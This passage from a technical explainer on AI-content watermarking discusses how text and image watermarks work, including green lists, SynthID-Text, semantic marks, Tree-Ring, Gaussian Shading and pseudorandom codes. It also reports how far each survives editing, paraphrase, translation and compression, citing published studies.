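| 50% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

SynthID-Text, as Google published it, uses four preceding tokens, so its sensitivity to scattered edits should be closer to the last column.

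Real revisions are rarely this scattered. If an editor changes the same number of tokens but in one block of 60 in the middle of the passage, a four-token hash loses only 64 scored positions, and z is still about 3.8. Cropping the passage to half its length, with no other changes, does less harm than either edit and leaves z at 4.0.

Random replacement can only move the share of green tokens back towards chance. The forum post *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* considers a harsher case, in which the editor knows which words carry the mark and reverses them. Its hypothetical watermark is a feature that 43% of eligible words have in ordinary text and 75% have in marked text. About 22 eligible words then give odds of 99 to 1 that a text is marked. If the editor reverses enough of them to lower the 75% to 65%, the detector needs 189. At 55%, by the post's formula, no amount of text is enough,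 because the test compares the text with undamaged marked text and with ordinary text to see which it resembles more. A test of only whether 55% is above 43% would reach z = 4 after about 270 eligible words. But an editor who could see the marks could keep reversing them until no signal was left, which is one reason to keep the key secret.

### Light edits

Many robustness studies report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many marked texts when its false positive rate is kept low. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches about half of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. With an AUC of 0.90, it catches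 about 30% at that rate and about 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

In 2023, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect their watermark from 35 tokens at p ≤ 0.01 even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Their scheme reads its random numbers from a list, so changing one token does not disrupt the watermark in the next. But they tested this on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which were not trained to follow instructions. On Alpaca-7B, which was, they could detect only about 25% of unedited responses, whose median length was around 100 tokens.

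*DualGuard* (2025) presents a newer scheme meant to withstand both paraphrase and forgery. Its AUC stayed above 0.95 after half of the words were swapped for synonyms. The type of edit also matters. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), marked texts were generally easier to detect after synonym swaps chosen to fit the context than after deletions.

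### Mixing with human text

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured how well a green-list watermark on LLaMA-7B can be detected when human text surrounds the marked passage. When a quarter of the document was marked, the AUC was below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for a similar case, above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens in 600, perhaps from a different detector. They also built a detector that uses the continuous stretch with the highest z-score, and it did much better than the standard one when only a tenth of the document was marked.

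TextSeal's developers placed a 400-token watermarked answer in Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document no longer reached p = 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Their localised search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3% of the text was watermarked. The search needs the watermarked text to stay in fairly large pieces. In an 8,000-token document, it succeeded when the 400 tokens were split into three pieces, but performed worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. Single sentences copied from a chatbot will usually be shorter than that.

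### Paraphrase and translation there and back

The most encouraging results on paraphrase also date from 2023, when Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrite marked texts completely. For texts that started at about 600 tokens, the AUC stayed above 0.9, although GPT-3.5 cut them to about 300. They also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite marked passages by hand, keeping the meaning and length while trying to remove the mark, with $100 gift certificates for the best. The students weakened the mark more than either program did, but the detector could still find it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A paraphrase keeps names, stock phrases and other short runs of the original, and each of these provides a little evidence of the mark.

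Those experiments used a distorting scheme, a one-token hash and models with high-entropy output, all of which help the detector. Detectors did worse in later tests. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) presents WaterPark, a platform for testing many watermarks against the same edits. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites its figures for SynthID-Text, whose true positive rate fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One pass through ChatGPT brought the rate below 30% for every scheme in the comparison. The choice of model mattered almost as much as the edit. Under the same conditions, the detector caught 85.8% of green-list texts from OPT-1.3B but 33.4% of those from a Llama 3 model.

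Tamim and Khan's own experiment is weaker evidence against watermarks than its removal rates suggest. After paraphrasing, the detectors missed every green-list text that they had caught before, and 58 of 59 paraphrases of SynthID-Text output. But they had also missed 70–83% of the marked texts before paraphrasing, so the removal rates come from repeated paraphrases of only five to nine original texts per scheme. In a smaller test, reported in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) detected four of five SynthID-Text outputs from Gemma, all by narrow margins, and none after GPT-4o had paraphrased or summarised them. Small tests like these show that a watermark in a text of ordinary length leaves detectors little margin. They can't give a reliable removal rate for the versions that Google and Anthropic run, which no outsider has been able to measure.

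Translation there and back often does less damage than a free rewrite, since the translator tries to keep the sentence. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a different way of marking, in which instructions in the prompt tell a trained model to write with a hidden pattern. Before editing, the AUC was at least 0.99 for all three kinds of pattern:

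| Change to the text | AUC, lowest to highest of three patterns |
|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 0.87–0.90 |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 0.80–0.87 |
| Into French and back | 0.93–0.98 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.60–0.89 |

The patterns are not token-level marks like SynthID-Text, so the numbers don't apply to those marks. The summary was the most damaging edit for two of the three patterns, which is expected because it discards most of the original wording.

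Longer text can still make up for some of the signal lost to editing. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing and translation through Chinese both weakened detection of a green-list-style mark, but that the signal grew stronger as the passages got longer.

The companies describe similar limits. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID-Text still works after cropping, a few word changes or mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation into another language can greatly reduce detection confidence. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It adds that one can question whether such a text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but a text rewritten by a second model is still machine-written even though the original watermark is gone.

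### Code, facts and proofreading

A model has few choices about what to write when it states facts or writes code, so there is little watermark to detect even before any editing. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is sparser in both, though code comments leave more freedom.

Nemecek and colleagues (2026) tested watermark detection on code written for 364 programming problems. Detection was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of those from Gemma reached 200 tokens. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls low-entropy text such as code and factual answers "fundamentally unwatermarkable". That is about right for a short function or a one-line answer, but too strong for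 a long program with many comments and freely chosen names, where small amounts of evidence can add up.

Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to watermarking all text from supported models, including text from its programming tool, Claude Code. The watermark can't be reliably detected in all of that text, so a developer who finds no mark in a file learns almost nothing about who wrote it.

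Proofreading gives a similar result, even though Claude generates every word of the corrected essay again, including the ones it leaves alone. A model told to change only the grammar is nearly certain to copy the next word, so the key has no influence on those words. Suppose Claude returns 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are corrections with some freedom of choice. In green-list terms, if 70% of those 20 are green and half of the other 980 are, the total is 504 green tokens and z is about 0.25.

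Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that human writing could test positive if press officers use Claude only to clean up, format or translate it. Anthropic says this is unlikely for light proofreading because there may be too few changes to detect. It becomes more likely as Claude rewrites more whole sentences. Anthropic acknowledges that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

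Translating a text into another language replaces all its tokens, so a token-level mark from the model that wrote the original is lost. If Claude does the translating, the result carries Claude's mark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. But the source text limits which words Claude can choose. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) treats translation as a low-entropy task, so a translated page may well carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length.

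### Marks on meaning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, put the mark on the meaning of whole sentences, which a paraphrase largely keeps:

1. An encoder, a separate neural network, turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A hash divides the space of possible meanings into regions, and the key labels some of them as marked.
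3. The language model proposes a sentence. If it falls outside the marked regions, the software discards it and asks for another.
4. The detector encodes each sentence of a text and counts how many fall in marked regions.

A reworded sentence usually stays close to its original position, often in the same region. Hou and colleagues found that their watermark withstood several paraphrasing programs better than the best earlier scheme did, including one program they designed to avoid repeating pairs of words from the original.

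Semantic watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. If half of the regions are marked, the lowest p-value a ten-sentence text can reach is about one in 1,000, and only when every sentence is in a marked region. A platform that wants one false alarm in a million therefore needs at least 20 intact sentences. The model also has to write about two sentences for each one it keeps. TextSeal's developers left semantic schemes out of their comparison because the extra encoder makes them harder to deploy.

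Other schemes keep the token-level signal but use the text's meaning to control it. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) describes one called SIR, which hashes the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens, as a green list would, so replacing a recent word with a synonym no longer scrambles the list. Its successor, XSIR, is meant to preserve the watermark across languages. *PASA* (2026) also ties its random numbers to meaning, and it held up better than token-level watermarks when Dipper changed and reordered the words.

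In ordinary prose, marks on meaning seem to survive paraphrase better, though most of the evidence comes from the people who designed them. It is less clear which of these schemes survives best. In tests by its designers, the dual-embedding scheme was the strongest of those compared after translation into German and French. After paraphrase, which scheme came first at a 1% false positive rate depended on whether the designers set the threshold using unmarked text from people or from the model.

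Watermarks based on meaning work poorly when the meaning is already fixed, as in translation. All acceptable translations of a sentence say nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall in the same region, and generating another version rarely produces one in a different region. *Semantic Differentiation* reports that SemStamp performs weakly on such tasks even when nobody edits the text. Its own scheme, SeqMark, separates similar sentences more finely, so that the key can be used to choose among them. But a strong paraphrase can then move a sentence into a different region, which is the weakness that watermarks based on meaning were meant to avoid.

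## How is a watermark put into an image?

A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, and viewers don't notice if most of them become very slightly lighter or darker. Software can therefore mark a finished picture without changing what it shows. With a diffusion model, the software can instead mark the random noise that the model turns into the picture.

### A faint pattern in the frequencies

Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, proposed a mark made of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and added too faintly for anyone to notice. Engineers call this spread-spectrum marking, after a radio technique that spreads a signal over so many frequencies that each one carries very little of it. In a simple version, the software does three things:

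1. It converts the picture into frequency coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave-like pattern is present, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture.
2. It uses the key to generate a random value $w_i$, either +1 or −1, for each coefficient it will mark.
3. It multiplies each value by a small strength α, adds the result to the coefficient, and converts everything back into pixels.

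Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996) argued in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* that the mark should go in the components of an image that matter most to the eye. Changes to the finest texture are harder to see, but compression discards the components that people don't notice, and would remove a mark hidden in them.

To check a picture, the detector multiplies each coefficient $y_i$ by the key's value for it and adds up the results. This sum is the correlation between the picture and the pattern. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In a marked one, each of the $n$ coefficients contributes an extra α. If the coefficients themselves vary with standard deviation σ, the expected score, measured in standard deviations, is

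$$z = \frac{\alpha n}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the software marks 10,000 coefficients with strength 0.5, and the picture's own variation has a standard deviation of 10. The mark adds 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 to the sum, while the picture's own variation typically shifts it by about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. The expected score is 5 standard deviations, even though the mark changes each coefficient by only a twentieth of its standard deviation. About one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures would score that high.

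Five is only the average for marked pictures. A false positive rate of one in a million needs a threshold of about 4.75, at which the detector would miss about 40% of marked pictures. Raising the strength to 0.8 moves the average to 8, and the detector then misses fewer than one in a thousand.

Nearly all the noise in this example comes from the picture itself. Cox and colleagues' 1990s detector removed this noise by subtracting the unmarked original first. If that left only compression error with a standard deviation of 2, the same mark would score 25. A platform that scans unfamiliar pictures can't use this method because it doesn't have the originals.

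To embed a 32-bit payload, the software can split the 10,000 coefficients into 32 groups and reverse the sign of the pattern in each group whose bit is 0. Each group then has about 312 coefficients and an expected score of only 0.9, so the decoder gets roughly one bit in five wrong. Using all 262,144 coefficients raises the expected score to 4.5 per bit, but part of the mark is then in the fine detail that compression removes.

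Quantisation methods keep the picture from interfering with the mark. The software rounds each chosen coefficient to a grid, with some grid points standing for 0 and others for 1. Suppose multiples of 8 stand for 0, and the points halfway between them, such as 4, 12 and 20, stand for 1. A coefficient of 37.3 becomes 40 to record a 0 or 36 to record a 1. The decoder doesn't need the original image. It finds the nearest grid point, and reads the bit correctly as long as later edits have moved the coefficient by less than 2. A change in contrast can defeat the method, though, because it multiplies every coefficient and shifts the large ones off their grid points. In keyed versions, the key shifts the grid by a secret amount.

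### The mark in early Stable Diffusion

The public code for early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, watermarked images after generating them, using a method called DwtDct. This method combines a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail while preserving the location of each, with the cosine transform used in JPEG compression.

The mark was hard to detect even in unedited pictures. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, detected it in only 62% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, reported detecting it in 83–88% at a false positive rate of one in a million, which should have been harder. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues calculated their detection threshold theoretically, while Wen and colleagues seem to have set theirs using real unmarked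 pictures, whose decoded bits need not behave like fair coin flips.

The marking step was also a separate line in a public script, so anyone who ran the model on their own computer could delete it. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tuned the generator's decoder so that its weights produce the mark.

### Networks trained to hide and read a message

The designers of a spread-spectrum mark decide by hand which coefficients to change. From about 2017, researchers began to train neural networks to make that decision. An encoder network hides a message in a picture, a decoder network reads it back, and the two learn together by repeating the following steps on many pictures:

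1. The encoder receives a picture and a random string of bits, and produces a slightly altered picture.
2. The software damages the altered picture at random, for example by cropping, blurring or compressing it.
3. The decoder receives the damaged version and estimates each bit.
4. The software measures two errors, or losses, and adjusts both networks to reduce them.

If $x$ is the original picture, $x_w$ the marked one, $m$ the message and $\hat{m}$ the decoder's estimate, the total loss is

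$$L = \lambda_1\,\text{difference}(x, x_w) + \lambda_2\,\text{error}(m, \hat{m}).$$

The designer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Increasing $\lambda_1$ makes the mark fainter but means more bits are lost after edits, while increasing $\lambda_2$ makes the message easier to recover but may make the mark visible. Some systems add a third network that learns to distinguish marked from unmarked pictures, and penalise the encoder whenever this network succeeds.

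The simulated damage trains the networks to spread each bit widely and to avoid detail that compression removes. Training does not reward resistance to edits that the designer left out. JPEG compression is difficult to include because training relies on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. JPEG rounds its coefficients, so a small change usually leaves the rounded number the same. Designers therefore often train with a smooth approximation of JPEG and test with actual JPEG compression.

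These systems often have no separate key. The secret is in the trained networks, so an attacker who obtains the decoder learns much more than they would from one yes-or-no answer. Google's SynthID-Image also relies on a trained encoder and decoder.

A detector can turn the decoded bits into a yes-or-no answer by comparing them with a known message. If the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are like independent, fair coin flips, a 48-bit message needs 41 matching bits to keep the false positive rate below one in a million. A 32-bit message needs 30, so detection fails if editing flips more than two bits. But training doesn't ensure that bits from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips, so the operator has to check the false positive rate on real photographs.

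StegaStamp is a 96-bit scheme designed so that its message survives when someone prints a picture and photographs the print. Gunn, Zhao and Song (*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, 2024) found that it visibly blurred images and reduced their quality more than any other post-hoc scheme they tested.

Encoders that work on pixels also add computing time. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents DistSeal, which trains the marking networks on the latent instead. Its mark is about as hard to see as pixel-based ones and can be added up to 20 times faster. DistSeal works with both diffusion models and models that generate a picture piece by piece.

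### Recovering the starting noise

A post-hoc encoder alters an existing picture, whereas a mark in the starting noise helps determine which picture the model produces, so there is no unmarked original. For a 512 × 512 picture, Stable Diffusion starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers and the prompt determine the whole picture, unless the software adds more randomness during generation.

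The detector has to get back to those numbers, and it does so by running the generator in reverse. Let $x_t$ be the latent at step $t$, where a high $t$ means mostly noise, and let $e_t$ be the noise that the network predicts in it. A schedule fixed in advance sets how much of each latent is picture, $s_t$, and how much is noise, $n_t$. As $t$ rises, $s_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0, while $n_t$ does the opposite. At each step of generation, the software takes out the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent,

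$$\hat{c} = \frac{x_t - n_t e_t}{s_t},$$

and then mixes that noise back in at a slightly lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = s_{t-1}\hat{c} + n_{t-1} e_t.$$

This procedure is called DDIM sampling. To invert it, the detector first uses the generator's image encoder to turn the picture into a latent. It then applies the same equations with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$, adding noise instead of removing it. The inversion is approximate, because an exact reversal would need the network's prediction for $x_{t+1}$, which the detector has not computed yet. The detector uses the prediction for $x_t$ instead, which is nearly the same if the steps are small.

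The detector usually doesn't know the prompt either, so it runs the network with an empty one. Wen and colleagues found that the recovered noise was still close enough to the original to reveal a mark.

### Tree-Ring

Wen and colleagues put their mark in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. This transform describes the array as a sum of waves, with the slowest waves at the centre. They replace the values in a circle around the centre with a key pattern, convert the array back and let the model generate the picture as usual. They tried three kinds of pattern:

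- All zeros. This tolerates many edits, but it looks least like ordinary noise and allows only one key.
- Random values from a bell curve. These disturb the noise least but don't survive rotation.
- Concentric rings, each with a single random value, which give the scheme its name.

The rings are meant to survive rotation, since rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same at any angle. But Wen and colleagues put the rings in the noise, and an editor rotates the picture. No theorem guarantees that the symmetry survives the fifty neural network steps between the two, and they call it curious that the symmetry seemed to survive. After a 75° rotation, their detector had an AUC of 0.935.

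*Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports an attempt to repeat this with a new implementation, which matched the original on unedited pictures and came close after blurring. After rotation, however, its AUC was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. The result stayed poor with another version of Stable Diffusion and another sampling method. So resistance to rotation may depend on details of the implementation, and can't safely be assumed from the shape of the pattern.

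To test whether a picture carries the mark, the detector adds up the squared differences between the recovered Fourier values and the key, and converts the total into a p-value. The calculation assumes that inverting an unmarked picture yields normally distributed noise, and Wen and colleagues found that this is roughly true.

Tree-Ring carries no message. A company could in principle give each customer a different pattern, but Wen and colleagues left open how many patterns are possible. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites later work showing that the detector has trouble telling the patterns apart, so only a few are usable. The pattern also makes the noise slightly unlike real noise, which changes the pictures the model tends to produce.

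### Gaussian Shading

Gaussian Shading carries a message of 256 bits and keeps the noise in its normal distribution. Yang and colleagues embed the message as follows:

1. The software copies the message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent.
2. It encrypts the copies with a stream cipher, so that the result looks like a series of coin flips.
3. For each position, it draws a random number from the positive half of the bell curve if the encrypted bit is 1, and from the negative half if the bit is 0.
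4. The model turns the resulting noise into a picture as usual.

The third step can be written as a formula. If $b$ is the encrypted bit, $u$ a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that returns the point on the bell curve below which a given share of values lies, the starting noise at that position is

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+b}{2}\right).$$

With $u = 0.4$, a bit of 1 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.7) \approx 0.52$ and a bit of 0 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.2) \approx -0.84$. The encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so the two halves together form the ordinary bell curve.

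The detector inverts the picture, reads the sign of each number, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit. Even if inversion gets 30% of the signs wrong, scattered at random, the vote gets only about one message bit in 2,000 wrong.

Fewer copies leave room for a longer message but weaken the vote. Yang and colleagues measured the share of message bits that they recovered, before editing and averaged over nine kinds of edit:

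| Message length | Copies of each bit | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |

Yang and colleagues call the scheme "performance-lossless" and prove that nobody without the key can efficiently tell a marked picture from an ordinary one. The proof covers only single pictures. If a company reuses the same cipher key and message, the encrypted bits are also the same, so each position in the starting noise has the same sign in every picture. A user who requests twenty versions of a prompt then gets twenty pictures that started from similar noise.

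Gunn and colleagues tested the scheme with one fixed key and found that pictures from the same prompt were visibly more alike. They also concluded from Yang and colleagues' code that the published quality figures seem to have been measured with a new key for every picture.

Using a new key for each picture restores the guarantee, but the detector then has to work out which key was used. In *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), the same team acknowledges that this makes keys hard to manage and presents a version that preserves the noise's normal distribution even with a fixed key.

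### Signs from a pseudorandom code

Gunn and colleagues solve the problem of the fixed key by generating a new pattern of signs for each picture, in such a way that one key recognises them all. They take the signs from a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. If $c_i$ is the code's value at position $i$ (+1 or −1) and $y_i$ is an ordinary draw from the bell curve, the starting noise is

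$$z_i = c_i\,|y_i|.$$

The key contains a long list of hidden relations, for example that the signs at three particular positions nearly always multiply to +1. In unmarked noise, such a relation holds half the time. After inversion, the detector counts how many relations still hold. If 30% of the recovered signs are wrong, an originally valid relation among three of them holds about 53% of the time. The detector can find this small excess by checking many relations. If 50% of the signs are wrong, the excess is zero. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) reports that, in practice too, the program that decodes the message fails consistently once the share of wrong signs approaches one half.

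The actual detector gives more weight to recovered numbers far from zero, since a small inversion error is less likely to have changed their sign. It also uses a more accurate inversion method than plain DDIM.

Gunn and colleagues tested whether outsiders could spot the mark by training an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. The classifier learned to identify new marked pictures perfectly for every other scheme they tried, including Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. For their own scheme, it memorised the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. One classifier's failure is weaker evidence than a proof, and the proof doesn't fully apply here because they chose settings outside the range it covers. They warn against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical.

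The scheme could reliably recover messages of 512 bits, and up to about 2,500 bits from unedited pictures. The operator sets a provable limit on false positives when creating the key.

No post-hoc mark can be undetectable in this sense, because anyone who has the unmarked picture can compare it with the marked one. This matters when a service marks a photograph that a user uploaded, but less when the service generates the picture and keeps the unmarked version private.

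### Models that generate pictures in sequence

Some image generators, like language models, produce a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for part of the picture at some level of detail, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, explain why biasing these tokens with a green list, as is done in text, works badly. A text detector can work from the tokens the model wrote, but an image detector has only pixels and must convert them back into tokens. With Infinity, a generator that has more than four billion possible tokens, only about 2.4% of the recovered tokens matched the originals, even in unedited pictures.

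Infinity builds each token from 32 bits, and about 77% of the bits came back correctly. A single wrong bit is enough to change the token, which is why bits survive so much better. BitMark (a different scheme from BiMark, the text watermark) therefore biases the bits:

1. The designer divides all short bit sequences of a certain length into a green half and a red half.
2. Before the model draws each bit, the software checks which value would complete a green sequence, and adds δ to that value's score.
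3. The detector converts the picture back into bits, counts the green sequences and computes the same z-score as for a green list in text.

With δ = 2, about 57.6% of sequences in marked pictures were green, compared with 49.7% in unmarked ones. The difference is small because many bits were already largely determined and re-encoding changes others. But a picture contains more than 300,000 of these sequences, so the average z-score was about 88.

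The usual formula seems to underestimate how often unmarked pictures score high. In one of Kerner and colleagues' tests, keeping false positives at 1% required a threshold of z = 6.8, while the formula gives about 2.3. Neighbouring bits in ordinary pictures are probably not independent, so an operator should set the threshold by testing real unmarked pictures.

BitMark distorts the model's choices, as a green list does. Kerner and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Compared with real photographs, unmarked output scored 33.4, while marked output scored 31.1 at δ = 2, 29.6 at δ = 3, 43 at δ = 4 and 127 at δ = 5. A secret bias is unlikely to make pictures better, so small FID differences are a poor guide to quality here, but the damage at high δ is clear.

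Checking a picture takes under half a second and needs only Infinity's image encoder and the lists.

### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

In most starting-noise schemes, the noise has nothing to do with the subject of the picture. An attacker who recovers the noise from a harmless marked picture can therefore use it to generate an offensive one, and the detector will attribute that to the company. Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, try to prevent this by making the noise depend on the content:

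1. The model generates a preliminary picture from the prompt, using ordinary noise.
2. A captioning model describes that picture in words, and another network turns the caption into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software divides the starting noise into 1,024 patches. For each patch, it compares the vector with seven random directions and records on which side of each the vector lies. This gives seven bits.
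4. It hashes the seven bits with the patch number and a secret value, and uses the result as the seed for that patch's noise.
5. The model generates the final picture from the assembled noise.

The detector captions the suspect picture and computes the noise that a picture with this content should have. It recovers the picture's actual noise by inversion and counts the patches where the two match. The company doesn't need a database of past pictures.

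Two captions of similar pictures produce vectors at a small angle θ to each other. The chance that all seven bits of a patch agree is

$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{7}.$$

This gives about 137 matching patches out of 1,024 at 45°, about 80 at 55° and about 44 at 65°. Arabi and colleagues set the threshold at the value for 55°. They calculate that the detector then finds the mark practically always at 45°, about half the time at 55° and less than once in a thousand times at 65°.

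The preliminary and final pictures come from the same prompt but different noise, so their captions can differ. Arabi and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of related captions to fine-tune the network that produces the vectors, so that related captions would have more similar vectors. Yossef and colleagues object that a caption may not describe a picture's appearance or composition, so an attacker could change those without affecting the match.

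Small additions are harder to catch than a completely new picture. When Arabi and colleagues pasted a cat or another object onto marked pictures, the caption test alone barely detected the change, with an AUC of 0.551. A second test checks each patch separately. Seven bits allow only 128 possible seeds per patch, so the company can try them all and find the area where none fits. Adding this test raised the AUC to 0.982, while the edited pictures still passed as marked under Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. However, Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL is easier to remove than some other schemes, and every request requires generating two pictures.

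### Payload, quality, access and cost

Gunn and colleagues compared several of these schemes on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their FID figures, given below, measure the distance from the model's own unmarked output. A fresh set of unmarked images scored 63.5.

| Scheme | Payload | FID | Needed to add the mark | Work for each check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd, a variant of DwtDct | 32 bits | 64.5 | Finished picture | A fast transform |
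| StegaStamp | 96 bits | 66.9 | Finished picture | One pass through a decoder |
| Tree-Ring | Zero-bit | 68.7 | Control of the starting noise | Inversion |
| Gaussian Shading, fixed key | 256 bits | 69.9 | Control of the starting noise | Inversion |
| Pseudorandom code | 512 bits | 63.7 | Control of the starting noise | Inversion |
| SEAL | Zero-bit | Not tested | Control of the starting noise and a preliminary picture | Captioning and inversion |
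| BitMark | Zero-bit | Not tested | Control of each bit as the model draws it | One pass through an encoder |

The pseudorandom code's own designers ran this comparison, which favours their method, but their theory predicts the result. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it reflects the loss of variety that a fixed key causes in Gaussian Shading. The gaps were smaller with a second set of prompts, where unmarked pictures scored 76.4, Tree-Ring 77.3 and Gaussian Shading 77.9. The old wavelet marks hardly change the FID because they alter pixels so little.

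Inversion takes much more computation than the other kinds of check. It usually takes 50 steps per picture, each of which runs the generator's network once, so a platform that scans a billion pictures would need 50 billion runs. Fewer steps may be enough. Yang and colleagues used ten steps and still recovered more than 99.9% of message bits from unedited pictures.

A detector that uses inversion also needs the weights of the model that made the picture, or a close substitute. A company that keeps its weights private therefore has to run every check itself, and a platform that checks for marks from ten generators may have to invert each picture ten times. Gunn and colleagues note that newer generators that use flow matching, a relative of diffusion, can carry the pseudorandom-code mark only if someone finds a good way to invert them.

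A post-hoc encoder avoids these difficulties. A company with several generators can apply the same mark to all their output, check for it with one decoder, and replace a generator without changing the decoder.

A business that only rents a generator through an API can also use a post-hoc mark, or it can apply Yossef and colleagues' method of requesting several pictures and using a key to choose which one to show. With 32 candidates, their detector had an AUC of 0.920 for one picture and 1.000 for ten pictures from the same source. On OpenAI's closed GPT Image model, with eight candidates for each picture shown, the AUC was 0.978 for groups of five pictures. As with text, the business pays for every candidate it discards.

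## How much editing does an image watermark survive?

Websites compress and resize most uploaded pictures, and people crop pictures, add filters and take screenshots. In-place edits, such as compression, noise and colour filters, change pixel values but leave every part of the picture where it was. Geometric edits, such as rotation, cropping and rescaling, move the parts. Photographing a print or a screen does both. Having another AI model redraw the picture damages most watermarks more than ordinary editing does.

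An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, tested three schemes against 26 kinds of edit and attack, using three sets of 5,000 pictures. They measured how many marked pictures the detector still caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are their results for ordinary edits, averaged over several strengths of each edit, some of them severe:

| Edit | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
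|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Added noise | 98% | 87% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Cropping and enlarging | 33% | 99.5% | 54% |

### Edits that leave the picture in place

In the earlier spread-spectrum example, the mark scored 5 standard deviations, and the picture's own variation had a standard deviation of 10. Suppose compression adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to each coefficient. The total standard deviation becomes √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2, and the score drops only to 4.9. An error as large as the picture's own variation would lower the score to 3.5, but it would also ruin the picture.

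An edit does more damage to the mark when it wipes out the coefficients that carry it, as heavy blur does to fine detail. In WAVES, An and colleagues found that blur removed Stable Signature's mark completely but also spoiled the pictures. They combined eight quality measures into one score, on which about 0.1 is a mild change and 0.9 a severe one compared with the other attacks they tried, and blur averaged 1.2. They also found that training Stable Signature's decoder on blurred and rotated pictures helped it withstand both edits but slightly reduced picture quality.

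In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, testing 32 schemes against 34 attacks at a stricter false positive rate of 0.01%. Many of the newer schemes tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. The old wavelet watermarks failed under most edits beyond mild compression. A longer payload did not by itself make a scheme more robust. ChunkySeal, a 2025 scheme that carries 1,024 bits, was no more robust than PixelSeal, also from 2025, which carries 256.

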